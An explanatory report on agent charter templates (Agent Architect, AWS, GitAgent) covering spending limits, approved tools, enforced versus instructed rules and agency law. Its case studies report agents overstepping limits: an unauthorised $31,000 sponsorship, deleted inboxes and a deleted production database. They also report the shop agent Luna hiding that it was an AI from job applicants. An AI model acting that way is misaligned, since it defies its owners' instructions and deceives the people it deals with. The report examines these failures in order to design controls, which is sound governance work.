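# Open-source charter templates for AI agents: roles, spending limits, approved tools and review

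## What an agent charter is and how its rules take effect

An agent charter is a written statement of what an AI agent is for, what it may do, spend and use, who is responsible for it, and when someone must review the charter. It serves roughly the same purpose as an employee's job description and signing limit. Companies and individual developers now publish free charter templates, which differ more than their similar headings suggest. Some are blank forms for a person to fill in, while others are sets of files that a program reads and acts on, so that a purchase above the limit fails regardless of what the agent was trying to do. Many templates mix the two, and it can be hard to tell which of their rules are actually enforced.

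### What an agent is

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves any action to its user. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, similarly defines agents as software that performs tasks autonomously. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task. This matters for charters because two runs of the same task can take different routes, so there is no single behaviour to inspect beforehand.

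The model cannot send or buy anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, such as the word "pay" with a payee and an amount. Other software, usually the developer's own, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* describes the same division of labour, but adds that the application checks each request before running it. A program can refuse a payment during that check, but can only report it once it has been made.

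An agent with tools may act on a mistake before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent one evening to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He woke to find that it had agreed, against his instructions, to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, which he could not pay. The bank may not help in such cases. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, argues that banks treat a purchase by an agent as the responsibility of whoever authorised it.

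How often agents misspend depends heavily on the model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 current models a client's wallet and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 fell for a trap at least once, and when a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The exact ranking should be treated with some caution because the budgets were tiny, each model tried each task only once, and the researchers' company runs the gateway the models used, but the spread between models is too wide for these limitations to explain.

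### The charter and its neighbours

A charter covers one agent, or one role that several agents can fill. The name varies. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system for protecting groups of agents, uses "Agent Charter" for a reusable contract that sets out a role's objective and the messages it may receive and send. *Agent Charter*, a blank form, has fields for owners, scope, prohibited actions and review. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* asks for a "job description" instead. In this report, a role definition is the part of a charter that sets out which job the agent does and what lies outside it, which is close to AWS's term. A charter is a standing document, and *Agent Instruction Template* separates it from a task specification, which governs a single piece of work.

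A charter is different from the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before the user's first message. People often confuse the two, and they may share sentences. But much of a charter is for people, such as the owner's name or the date of the next review, and a charter sentence reaches the model only if a person or program puts it in the system prompt.

A charter is also different from the agent's access permissions, which are what its passwords, keys and cards will open. A charter can rule out the customer database while the agent's login still works on it. The two easily become mismatched. The usual cause, as Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer at SHI, described it in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), is that people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to close them. A tool's own description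 doesn't establish that the agent may use it, either. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a description can tell an agent how to call a tool without authorising the call.

An organisation's general AI policy sits above its agent charters. It covers all staff and systems, and may follow a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which treats AI governance as a management system for the whole organisation. The policy might require every agent to have an owner, and the charter would name that owner. The word "policy" is also ambiguous, as Baracaldo (2026) shows in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Security engineers use it to mean formal access rules, application developers use it to mean limits on what an agent does and in what order, and in reinforcement learning it can mean the trained model itself. A template folder named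 "policies" could therefore contain any of these.

### Instructed rules and enforced rules

A rule can be instructed, meaning the agent reads it as text and is supposed to follow it, or enforced, meaning software outside the model checks it and can block actions that break it. Suppose an agent buys office supplies and must never spend over $25 on a purchase. The owner can write that limit into the prompt, set it in the payment software, or do both.

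The sentence in the prompt covers more cases because it applies, at least in principle, to every way of committing money, including a promise in an email. A sensible model will interpret it as also ruling out splitting a $40 order in two to stay under the limit. An agent with the limit in its prompt can also look for a cheaper stapler before a purchase is refused. But the sentence can't stop a $60 payment that the model requests anyway. Kaptein and colleagues note that prompting makes bad sequences of actions less likely but doesn't make any of them impossible.

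Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, measured how much putting rules in an agent's prompt reduces breaches. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break rules such as limits on amounts. Without the rules in its prompt, the agent carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of these episodes. With them, it did so in between 13% and 15%, and it also refused around 9% of harmless requests. The breach rate should be lower in an ordinary office, where far fewer requests are hostile, but the measured rate is still uncomfortably high for a rule about money.

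An agent can also lose an instruction. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox before the agent deleted her real one. In a post that appears on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

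None of this affects a check in the payment software. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lets a business cap each purchase on a card, and a $25 cap applies regardless of what is in the model's context or missing from it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, likewise states that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

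The check also has gaps, though different ones. Tips and fees can arrive later and push a charge over the limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives an example in which a business authorises $75 and the seller collects $92. Stripe's running totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent making many small purchases could exceed a monthly cap before the totals update. Stripe lets a business run its own check on every purchase, but if that check takes longer than two seconds, the card's standard rules apply by default.

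Other gaps arise because a check covers only some of an agent's actions. A card limit, for example, applies only to charges on the card. Heyneman's agent made its promise in a conversation, so there was no charge to decline. Annica Benning, a communications professional, had an agent that sent her a link to approve each credit card purchase. She said in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* that it bought a bikini without her approval because the money came from store credit.

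A spending limit also doesn't prevent unnecessary purchases that fall under it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a second time for a filing it already had and finished at $0.013, well under its $0.024 budget. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the repeat charge, bought the document elsewhere and spent more, $0.022, but only Opus passed. A per-purchase limit would also allow forty purchases of $24, so charters usually also need a budget cap on what an agent may spend in a period or on a task.

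Not every rule can become a check of this kind. Baracaldo sorts rules by how precise they are. A program can apply a precise rule, such as a list of forbidden words, the same way every time, but any method of applying a vague one, such as "Do not flatter the user", will sometimes get it wrong. She accepts instructions as guidance but objects to what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, which means relying on a request to the model when a hard check is available for a precise rule. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

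A second model that judges each proposed action is a middle option between a sentence in the charter and a hard check. Shang and colleagues trained one, and forbidden actions got past it in about 8% of hostile episodes. Such a guard counts as enforcement because it sits outside the agent's model and can block actions, but it can miss some, so a rule enforced this way is not certain to hold.

Kaptein and colleagues raise two further complications. First, most permission systems check one action at a time, but some breaches arise only from a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to email an outsider, yet doing one after the other may leak data. Second, a template may include a real checking program but leave it to the agent to call it. If the agent can skip the call, the rule is still an instructed one, even if the program works correctly.

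### What makes a template open source

A template is a reusable charter, form or set of files that a builder copies and adapts. The Star describes open-source software as code that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, and the same idea applies to templates. Permission comes from a licence, a short legal text usually kept in a separate file next to the template. It typically lets anyone copy, change and share the material, on conditions such as keeping the author's copyright notice. Anyone can read a form on a public web page, but if it has no licence, the author normally keeps the right to copy and adapt it. Common open-source licences also disclaim any warranty, so having a licence doesn't show that a template works.

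The prose in these templates is mostly written in Markdown, which is plain text with a few marks for layout, such as a hash sign for a heading, a hyphen for a list item and vertical bars for a table. People and models can both read it without special software, which is why instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, use it. *Agent Charter* also has a filled-in Markdown version for an assistant that answers questions about personnel policy.

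Settings tend to be in YAML, a format of names and values in which indentation shows what belongs to what. An invented charter for the office-supplies agent might contain this:

```yaml
owner: Dana Reyes
purchase_limit_usd: 25
approved_tools:
  - search_catalogue
  - place_order
review_by: 2027-03-31
```

The `approved_tools` entry lists the two tools the agent may call. Calls to other tools are blocked only if a program reads the YAML file and controls the agent's access to its tools. If the same four settings are just pasted into a prompt, they are instructed rules.

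Git is a program that records every change to a folder of files, including the author, the time and the exact lines changed. Anyone with access to a charter's history can therefore see who raised the spending limit from $25 to $250, and when. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone with authority to accept it, so the charter's owner inside a company can refuse it. Builders also use pull requests to offer their improvements to a public template back to its author. These controls protect the charter only if the agent cannot accept its own proposals. Kaptein and colleagues note that agents able to run code can rewrite their own prompts, and suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered one before each task starts.

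### Questions to put to any template

Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn’t Have to Be Complicated*, reduces the official frameworks to four questions: what an agent may do, who is accountable for it, how people can stop it and how the business proves all this. Splitting these questions further helps when reading templates.

- Who owns the agent? The owner is a named person who answers for the agent and may change its charter. Glassman advised a business whose service agent had a generous budget for customer credits and no single owner; the credits crept up for weeks because each team assumed that another was watching.
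- What may it do, and what lies outside its job?
- What may it spend, per purchase and in total, and do the limits reach store credit, refunds and promises as well as cards?
- Which tools may it use, and what happens when it asks for one that is not on the list?
- When must it stop? An approval gate is a point at which the agent has to wait for a person's decision, and the details of the setting matter. In Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, a reviewer had chosen "Always" for a permission in Meta's Muse agent, thinking that it would still ask him about offers. It accepted $600 for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address.
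- What enforces each rule? This one needs an answer rule by rule, with the name of the program that does the checking and whether the agent can get around it. Where a template offers no answer, the rule is an instructed one.
- When does someone review the charter? A review trigger is a date or event that requires a fresh check. AWS recommends a review every quarter or whenever business requirements change. A new model should count as a trigger too, even one from the same maker: in Chen and colleagues' test, sellers tried nine times to charge Claude Opus 5.5 twice for the same data and nine times to do so to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus refused every time, and Sonnet paid every time.

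## A charter as a form to fill in: the Agent Architect and AWS templates

A blank form is the simplest kind of charter template. It contains no software, so somebody has to build the checks that enforce its rules. *Agent Charter*, a 12-part form on the Agent Architect website, is thorough enough to show what a charter needs to cover. AWS recommends an agent "job description" that is much shorter but gives more help with what to write. It appears in the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of advice for companies building agents on Amazon's cloud.

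### What each field is for

The form opens with a summary that lists the agent's name and use-case number, its business context, three owners, the platform it runs on, the environment, a risk tier and a lifecycle status. Several of these fields help readers match the document to a running system. The environment field, for instance, shows whether the charter covers a test copy or the live one. If it is blank, people who sign may think they are approving only a trial. The status is pre-filled as "Proposed". If it hasn't changed six months after the agent started making purchases, nobody has updated the charter since launch.

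The three owners are a business owner, a product owner and a technical owner. In a large company these may well be different people, since the person who wants the result is rarely the one who can switch the software off. But splitting ownership can also leave no one really responsible for the agent, as in Glassman's customer-credits case. A useful answer names a person instead of "the operations team" and adds which of the three owners has the final say, although the form has no field for this.

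The risk tier rates how much harm the agent could do, and normally determines how much checking it gets. The form doesn't supply a scale, so a reader can't interpret "medium" unless the company has defined it elsewhere. An entry such as "Tier 2 of 3, because it can spend $600 a month but cannot see personal data" is better, since it gives reasons a reader can dispute.

The outcome comes next, with a baseline, a target and a method of measurement. The baseline is the figure before the agent started, and people tend to skip it because collecting it delays the launch. An outcome such as "Improve purchasing efficiency" has neither a baseline nor a method, so nobody could show that the agent had failed.

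The scope part has separate spaces for what is in scope, what is out of scope and which actions are prohibited. The last two call for different behaviour. If a supplies agent is asked to book a flight, the request is out of scope and the agent should pass it to whoever handles travel. Splitting an order to stay under a limit is prohibited, even when the agent is doing its own job. A typical useless entry under prohibited actions is "anything illegal or unethical". The agent's owner presumably wanted that ruled out anyway, and no one can write a test for it.

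Under users and channels, the form separates authentication (who is asking) from authorisation (what that person may ask for). An entry such as "All staff, through chat" specifies neither, so it is unclear whether an intern can order a laptop. A table of the agent's information sources follows, with columns for each source's owner and freshness. The freshness entry for a price list needs a specific schedule, such as "Refreshed every night at 2 a.m." rather than "Updated regularly", so that someone can notice when the updates stop.

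The table of tools and actions is probably the most valuable part of the form. Its columns cover whether each tool reads or writes, which system it touches, what permission it needs, whether a person must approve its use and what record it leaves. A programmer could turn a well-completed row into a check with little discussion. A row that lists only "email" is too vague to use, because reading an inbox and sending from it are very different powers.

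The orchestration part covers how the work proceeds. Its most technical entry, "deterministic workflow points", refers to steps that ordinary code carries out the same way every time instead of leaving them to the model. It also has lines for human approval points, a fallback path and an escalation path. "Escalate if needed" is a common but inadequate entry because it includes neither a trigger nor a person to contact. The parts on memory and instructions cover what the agent may remember, how long the company keeps its records, and who may change the agent's prompt. For record retention, "in line with company policy" is acceptable only if the policy specifies a number of days.

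The form lists eight security controls in a separate table, with one column for the required control and another for evidence. One of the controls is a defence against prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message to make a model follow someone else's orders. The evidence column is the closest the form comes to recording what enforces a rule. A good entry names the program that does the checking and gives the date of its last test, rather than just saying that the agent has instructions not to do something.

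The eighth control, "cost control", is the only place in the form for money, and even that could refer to the cost of running the model. An owner whose agent buys things therefore has to add a section on spending, preferably near the top.

The last two parts cover running and approving the agent. The pause procedure should work even when the owner is asleep, so "contact IT" isn't enough. Retirement criteria are the conditions for shutting the agent down permanently. The approval table has rows for six roles, each with a name, a decision and a date. The technical owner from the first part isn't among them, although that person is likely to know whether the promised checks exist.

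### What AWS adds

The AWS job description has seven items: a name and identifier, the primary purpose, the people who depend on the agent, its level of autonomy, success criteria with targets, topics outside its scope, and escalation procedures. AWS wants business and technical staff to complete the description together and both sign it. AWS calls a written role the simplest control an agent can have and the one teams most often skip.

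The five levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, are observer, assistant, autonomous, orchestrator and innovator. The scale is useful in meetings because an agent that only reports needs far less supervision than one that acts. But it is too coarse for a spending rule. A purchasing agent might be autonomous for a $20 purchase and only an assistant for a $200 one, so limits have to be set for each action rather than for the whole agent.

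AWS is stronger on failure handling than *Agent Charter*, which has only the two blank lines for fallback and escalation. AWS recommends that builders decide before launch how the agent should respond when a request is outside its scope, a tool is unavailable, or it can't produce a confident answer. It suggests keeping a reduced service going, handing doubtful cases to a person, and logging out-of-scope requests in a consistent format. Confidence is the hardest of these triggers to rely on, since a model can be wrong without being unsure. A threshold on price or quantity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment.

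AWS also goes further than the Agent Architect form on enforcement. It tells builders to connect the role definition to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a product that applies topic restrictions and content filters each time the model runs. Guardrails could stop a supplies agent from giving medical advice, but not from placing a $400 order for printer paper, which is on topic. A spending limit therefore needs a separate check in the ordering or payment software. AWS sells the products it recommends, but the underlying advice applies on any platform.

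Neither template is clearly open source. The *Agent Charter* page offers its Markdown source for download but has no stated licence, and the AWS page has no terms for reusing its text. Anyone planning to publish an adapted version should first find each site's terms or ask for permission. Writing a new form that covers the same subjects in different words is safer and takes an afternoon.

### A completed charter for a purchasing assistant

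Suppose the office-supplies agent with the $25 limit works for a design studio of 12 people, where Dana Reyes is the office manager. The charter below follows the Agent Architect headings where they fit and adds a part on spending, which the template lacks. The studio, its vendors and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dana Reyes; Sam Okoro when she is away | Only their two accounts can change the charter file |
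| Purpose | Keep the 40 items on the stock list available in the studio | Nothing; the agent reads it |
| Buys alone | Stock-list items, up to $25 an order with tax and delivery, and up to $300 a month | The `place_order` program |
| Needs the owner's approval | Orders from $25.01 to $150; items not on the list; any order that takes the month's unapproved spending past $300 | `place_order` refuses without a recorded approval |
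| Never buys | Orders above $150; subscriptions; gift cards; anything on store credit | `place_order` has no such options; the card stops at $150 a purchase and $600 a month |
| Approved vendors | Harlow Paper, Tintwell Ink, Corran Cleaning | `place_order` accepts only these three |
| Approved tools | `search_catalogue`, `place_order`, `request_approval` | The application refuses all other calls |
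| Hands over to a person | A price more than 10% above the last order; a tool that fails twice; an item that all three vendors lack | `place_order` catches the price; the agent reads the rest |
| Public name | "Automated supplies assistant"; vendors have the $150 ceiling in writing | Account settings; a letter from the owner |
| Success measure | Missing items: 3 or fewer a quarter (9 before). Spending: $400 a month or less ($380 before) | The owner counts both |
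| Pause | Freeze the card and switch off `place_order` | The card provider and the application |
| Next review | 31 March 2027, or before any change of model | A calendar entry |

The card has a higher limit than the agent's own allowance because a card capped at $25 would decline the larger orders Dana had approved. So the ordering program separates approved orders from unapproved ones, and the card limits spending if that program fails. On its own, the agent can place at most 12 orders a month at the full $25.

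Small details of wording change how these limits work. Paper at $22.40 with $4.10 for delivery comes to $26.50 and needs approval, even though the paper alone would not. Two $20 orders to the same vendor on the same day should count as one $40 order, so that the agent can't get around the limit by splitting a purchase. Each approval covers a single order with a stated total, and a request lapses if Dana hasn't replied within two working days. These rules avoid the kind of standing permission through which the Muse user lost his keyboard. Because sellers can sometimes collect more than a card's authorised amount, Dana also compares the monthly statement with the orders.

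The assistant has no email tool, so it can't negotiate with vendors or promise them anything. This prevents it from committing the studio to a deal the way Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship. An agent that could write to vendors might get a discount, but on $400 a month the discount is unlikely to be worth the risk.

### Two vague clauses made testable

A first draft of this charter might well have contained the sentence "The assistant may make small, routine purchases and should escalate anything unusual." Everyone would agree with it and nobody could check it. Here is a rewrite that a programmer can implement and an owner can test:

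> The assistant may place an order without approval only if every item is on the stock list, the vendor is on the approved list, the total with tax and delivery is $25 or less, and the month's unapproved orders stay at or below $300. Otherwise it sends the owner a request and waits.

Four trial orders are enough to test the $25 limit. Orders of $24.99 and $25.00 should go through. An order of $25.01 and an order of $22 plus $4 for delivery should both wait for Dana.

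Real prompts contain vague limits too. Anthropic published part of the instructions for Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent ran a real vending-machine business. Anthropic told the agent that its storeroom holds about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". An order of 45 might or might not be excessive, and the limit doesn't account for stock already on the shelf. A testable version would be "No order may bring the stock of any product above 30 units, counting units already on their way." With 22 units in store and 5 in transit, the agent could order at most 3 more.

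The precise versions can miss problems that no one foresaw, such as a vendor that changes its bank details. "Anything unusual" at least loosely covers them. It makes sense to keep a general sentence like that in the agent's prompt as guidance, as long as the owner doesn't count it as a control.

### Why the success measure belongs in the charter

AWS warns that success criteria fail when they track what is easy to measure. Its example is a customer support agent with a target for response time but none for the share of problems it resolves. That agent's response times can improve while customers give up on getting their problems solved.

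Economists have a precise account of why this happens with people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, not all of which the employer can measure equally well. Take the case of two tasks, where the employer can measure only the first and where more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly to the worker. The worker will do some of the second task without any reward. A bonus on the first task then raises measured work and lowers unmeasured work, and whether the bonus is worth paying depends on the sign of

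b₁ − d × b₂

Here b₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, b₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If b₁ is $10, b₂ is $15 and d is 0.8, the result is 10 − 12, or −$2. Paying for the measured task then makes the employer worse off, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why firms pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output are available.

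The result doesn't automatically carry over to AI agents. An agent draws no wage and doesn't get tired, so there is no bonus to set and no fixed stock of effort to divide. But a prompt that names one number can still lead a model to sacrifice other things to improve it. The 1991 model also describes the people around the agent quite well, because their time is limited, and if their manager watches one figure, they will adjust prompts and swap models until that figure improves.

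Dana's supplies charter counts both missing items and monthly spending, because the agent could do well on the first alone by filling a cupboard with ink, and on the second alone by buying nothing. Neither figure measures whether the paper jams the printer, so she might also ask the staff about that once a quarter.

Listing these figures in the charter rather than on a dashboard puts them beside the scope and the prohibited actions, so the people signing can see which duties have no measure. Writing them down before launch also makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. Any review can use AWS's test of whether a measure improves when the business result behind it improves.

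### What an agent's title can commit its owner to

A vendor normally won't see an agent's charter, and the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, takes the vendor's view into account.

In US law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a company. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, part of a free online law textbook, quotes the standard definition: an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to take the action. A charter is one way to convey what the principal wants. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. The principal is then bound, even if it privately told the agent the opposite.

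Owners have some protection because the belief must trace back to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. A party claiming apparent agency must prove that the principal caused the belief and that the party reasonably relied on it to its detriment.

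Suppose the studio gave its assistant an email account and listed it on the company website as "Head of Purchasing", and the assistant then ordered $900 of chairs. The assistant had no actual authority to place the order, because its charter limits it to $150. But the seller would have a respectable case, because the studio chose the title, heads of purchasing commonly buy furniture, and the seller didn't know about the charter. The case would be weaker if the title had appeared only in a message the assistant wrote by itself. With software, though, these two situations are rather hard to separate, since the company also writes the prompt, provides the email address and decides whether anyone reads the assistant's messages.

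How far these rules apply to AI is less settled. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and software isn't a legal person. The Restatement is also an influential summary of the law, not a statute. A court might apply apparent authority by analogy, or it might treat the software as a tool and its messages as the company's own. The second approach probably wouldn't be better for the owner, who couldn't then argue that a separate agent had exceeded its authority.

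An easy precaution is to give the agent a modest public title and tell vendors its spending limit, as the "public name" row of the supplies charter does. A vendor that has the $150 limit in writing can hardly claim that it reasonably relied on a $900 order. *Agent Charter* has a field for the agent's name but none for its public title.

### The shop that Andon Labs gave to an agent

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, opened a shop in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna received a corporate credit card, internet access, and a $100,000 budget to design and open the shop, choose the goods and hire workers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", as the company put it in a launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*.

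Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on The New York Times, gives the rent as $7,500 a month and identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, now well behind the newest Claude models. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years. The whole budget would cover about 13 months of rent, leaving nothing for stock or wages.

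The goal was to turn a profit. Luna estimated that it could do so in three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders considered that unlikely. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of an early Bloomberg report, which the Ukrainian site bzh.life summarised in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It was still losing money in September, when SFGate's reporter found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

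Luna did have some limits. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it needed approval from a board at Andon Labs for changes to opening hours, large capital spending and policy shifts. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" as reasons to ask the board. The two lists don't match and neither includes a dollar figure. An agent's description of its own rules is also weak evidence of what they are. Andon Labs itself employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported, which limits how much Luna's mistakes could hurt them.

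Andon Labs deliberately let the agent act freely to find out what it would do. The agent's record is still useful for examining what a charter might have changed.

Over-ordering is the most promising case for a charter. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) has the best-known example in its title. Spider's Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale in the shop. A spending limit might not have blocked that order, because the covers are cheap, but a maximum quantity per product, set in the ordering software, would have. Luna also told Sherwood News that it kept reordering bottled water without considering whether the shop needed it, until a board member objected. If a charter had ended automatic reorders after, say, 60 days, the question would have come up sooner.

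Wren, a second agent that answered the shop's phone, told the Sherwood reporter that someone would call back. Luna explained afterwards that it could receive calls but not make them, and that it had failed to tell Wren so. A tools table like the one in *Agent Charter* would help if both agents' prompts drew on it. It would also have given the reporter more reliable evidence than Luna's own account. According to bzh.life, Luna had instructed painters by phone before the opening, so its tools may have changed, or the painters may have called in.

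A charter would probably have helped with honesty towards job applicants as well. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, describes Luna choosing not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring them. In one interview the subject came up only because the candidate remarked that the camera was off. This is close to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since profit and hiring were visible goals and nobody measured candour. A prohibition in the prompt would have made concealment less likely, but software that opened every job advertisement with a fixed sentence disclosing that Luna was an AI would have informed every candidate who read it.

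Luna's title was a different kind of problem. The shop's website, Andon Market, carries a quotation signed "Luna, Owner", and Luna introduced itself to Sherwood as the shop's "AI owner", though it acknowledged in the same interview that Andon Labs owns the business. A wholesaler who took an ordinary stock order from the shop's "owner" on the company's card would have good grounds to expect payment, while a landlord who offered Luna a second lease would have more reason to check its authority. A private charter couldn't have changed either party's position, but a rule about the titles Luna used in public could have.

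Other failures were matters of competence. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days, and at first Luna scheduled too few people for the weekend peak. A clause telling Luna to schedule enough staff would have been pointless, because it was presumably already trying to. One of the form's deterministic workflow points, in this case a program that rejects any rota with an unstaffed opening hour, might have worked. The shop also lost money. A charter can't make people want the goods, but its retirement criteria could have set the loss at which Andon Labs would close the shop or replace the manager.

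Luna told Sherwood News that the board had criticised it for being too cautious about prices and stock, and had told it to do the analysis and decide for itself. A charter that required a person to approve every order would have made this worse, which is a reason to set limits on amount and quantity and let the agent act without approval below them.

In the most instructive failure, Luna went months without applying the attendance policy in a staff handbook it had produced itself. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts during that time. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report, adds that the handbook prescribed a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*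 (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Once people reminded Luna of the handbook, it decided to dismiss the employee. According to The Star, Andon Labs conceded in its August post that this was "one where we had to remind her to act".

So Luna lost a clear, countable rule in its own words, as Yue's agent had lost hers. A longer charter stored in the same place would have been lost too. Time-clock software could have counted the late arrivals and, on the third, alerted both Luna and a person at Andon Labs, regardless of what Luna remembered. A person should be alerted because the next step affects someone's job. Barmann notes that after the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed their first scheduled interview.

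## A role definition as files in a repository: GitAgent

GitAgent is a free standard for describing an AI agent as a set of text files in a repository, which is a folder whose changes Git records. Like the forms from Agent Architect and AWS, these files can be read by people, but software reads them too. A command-line tool checks them for errors and converts them into the formats used by various agent programs.

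Lyzr, a company with its own platform for running agents, maintains GitAgent under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. According to OpenGAP's *Releases*, the first public version came out in February 2026 as GitAgent, and the project became GitAgentProtocol in April and OpenGAP in May. Lyzr's *OpenGAP* now uses "OpenGAP" for the specification and "GitAgent" for the software that implements it. The old `gitagent` command still works.

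### What goes in each file

A GitAgent repository can contain more than a dozen files and folders, but the role definition is in four files. The last column shows what Dana Reyes might write for the studio's supplies assistant.

| File | What belongs in it | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent.yaml` | Name, version, preferred model, tools, compliance settings | Yes | The three approved tools |
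| `SOUL.md` | Identity, personality, style, values | Yes | "You keep the studio's 40 stock items available." |
| `RULES.md` | What the agent must always or never do | No | "Never buy gift cards or subscriptions." |
| `DUTIES.md` | The agent's role, and which roles must stay separate | No | "You may request an order above $25 but not approve it." |

Because the two rule files are optional, an agent can pass validation with a name and a personality but no limits. It can also pass without an owner. The sample manifest in Lyzr's *agent.yaml Reference* has an `author` field, but the author may have left the company by the time the agent causes a problem. Dana could put her name, her deputy's name and the review date in `DUTIES.md`. The tool won't check them, but readers will see them.

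Only `agent.yaml` has a strict schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the fields a file needs and the values they can take. The tool can reject an `agent.yaml` with no version number, but it can't detect that "avoid large orders" in `RULES.md` is too vague to follow. GitAgent calls the contents of `RULES.md` "hard constraints", but they are plain text, so they are instructed rules unless someone builds a check for them.

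The documentation is inconsistent on some details. GitAgent's minimal manifest starts with a `spec_version` field and doesn't specify a model, whereas a compliance page from Lyzr lists an `opengap` field and a model as required. Running the validator on a test file is the quickest way to find out what the installed version accepts.

### Keeping the maker apart from the checker

Segregation of duties, a rule accountants relied on long before AI, means that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* warns that having one person create, approve and reconcile the same transaction increases the opportunity for mistakes and fraud. Microsoft's *Set up and apply segregation of duties* gives the example of an employee who both confirms that goods have arrived and pays the vendor, and so could pay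 for a delivery that never came.

GitAgent's own example is a lender with two agents, `loan-originator` and `credit-reviewer`. The settings go in `agent.yaml`:

- **Roles:** a maker can create and submit proposals, and a checker can review, approve or reject them.
- **Conflicts:** the pair `[maker, checker]` means that no agent may hold both roles.
- **Assignments:** `loan-originator` is a maker and `credit-reviewer` is a checker.
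- **Handoffs:** a credit decision needs both roles and an approval.
- **Enforcement:** either `strict` or `advisory`.

Suppose loan applications pile up, and someone tries to clear them faster by letting the originator approve loans as well:

```yaml
conflicts:
  - [maker, checker]
assignments:
  loan-originator: [maker, checker]   # fails
  credit-reviewer: [checker]
enforcement: strict
```

The assignment fails because `loan-originator` now holds both roles in a forbidden pair. The failure blocks deployment in `strict` mode, but in `advisory` mode the validator only prints a warning, so the agent that writes loan proposals can be deployed with the power to approve them. Advisory mode is reasonable for a few weeks while a company counts the existing agents that break the rule, but a lender shouldn't leave it on after that.

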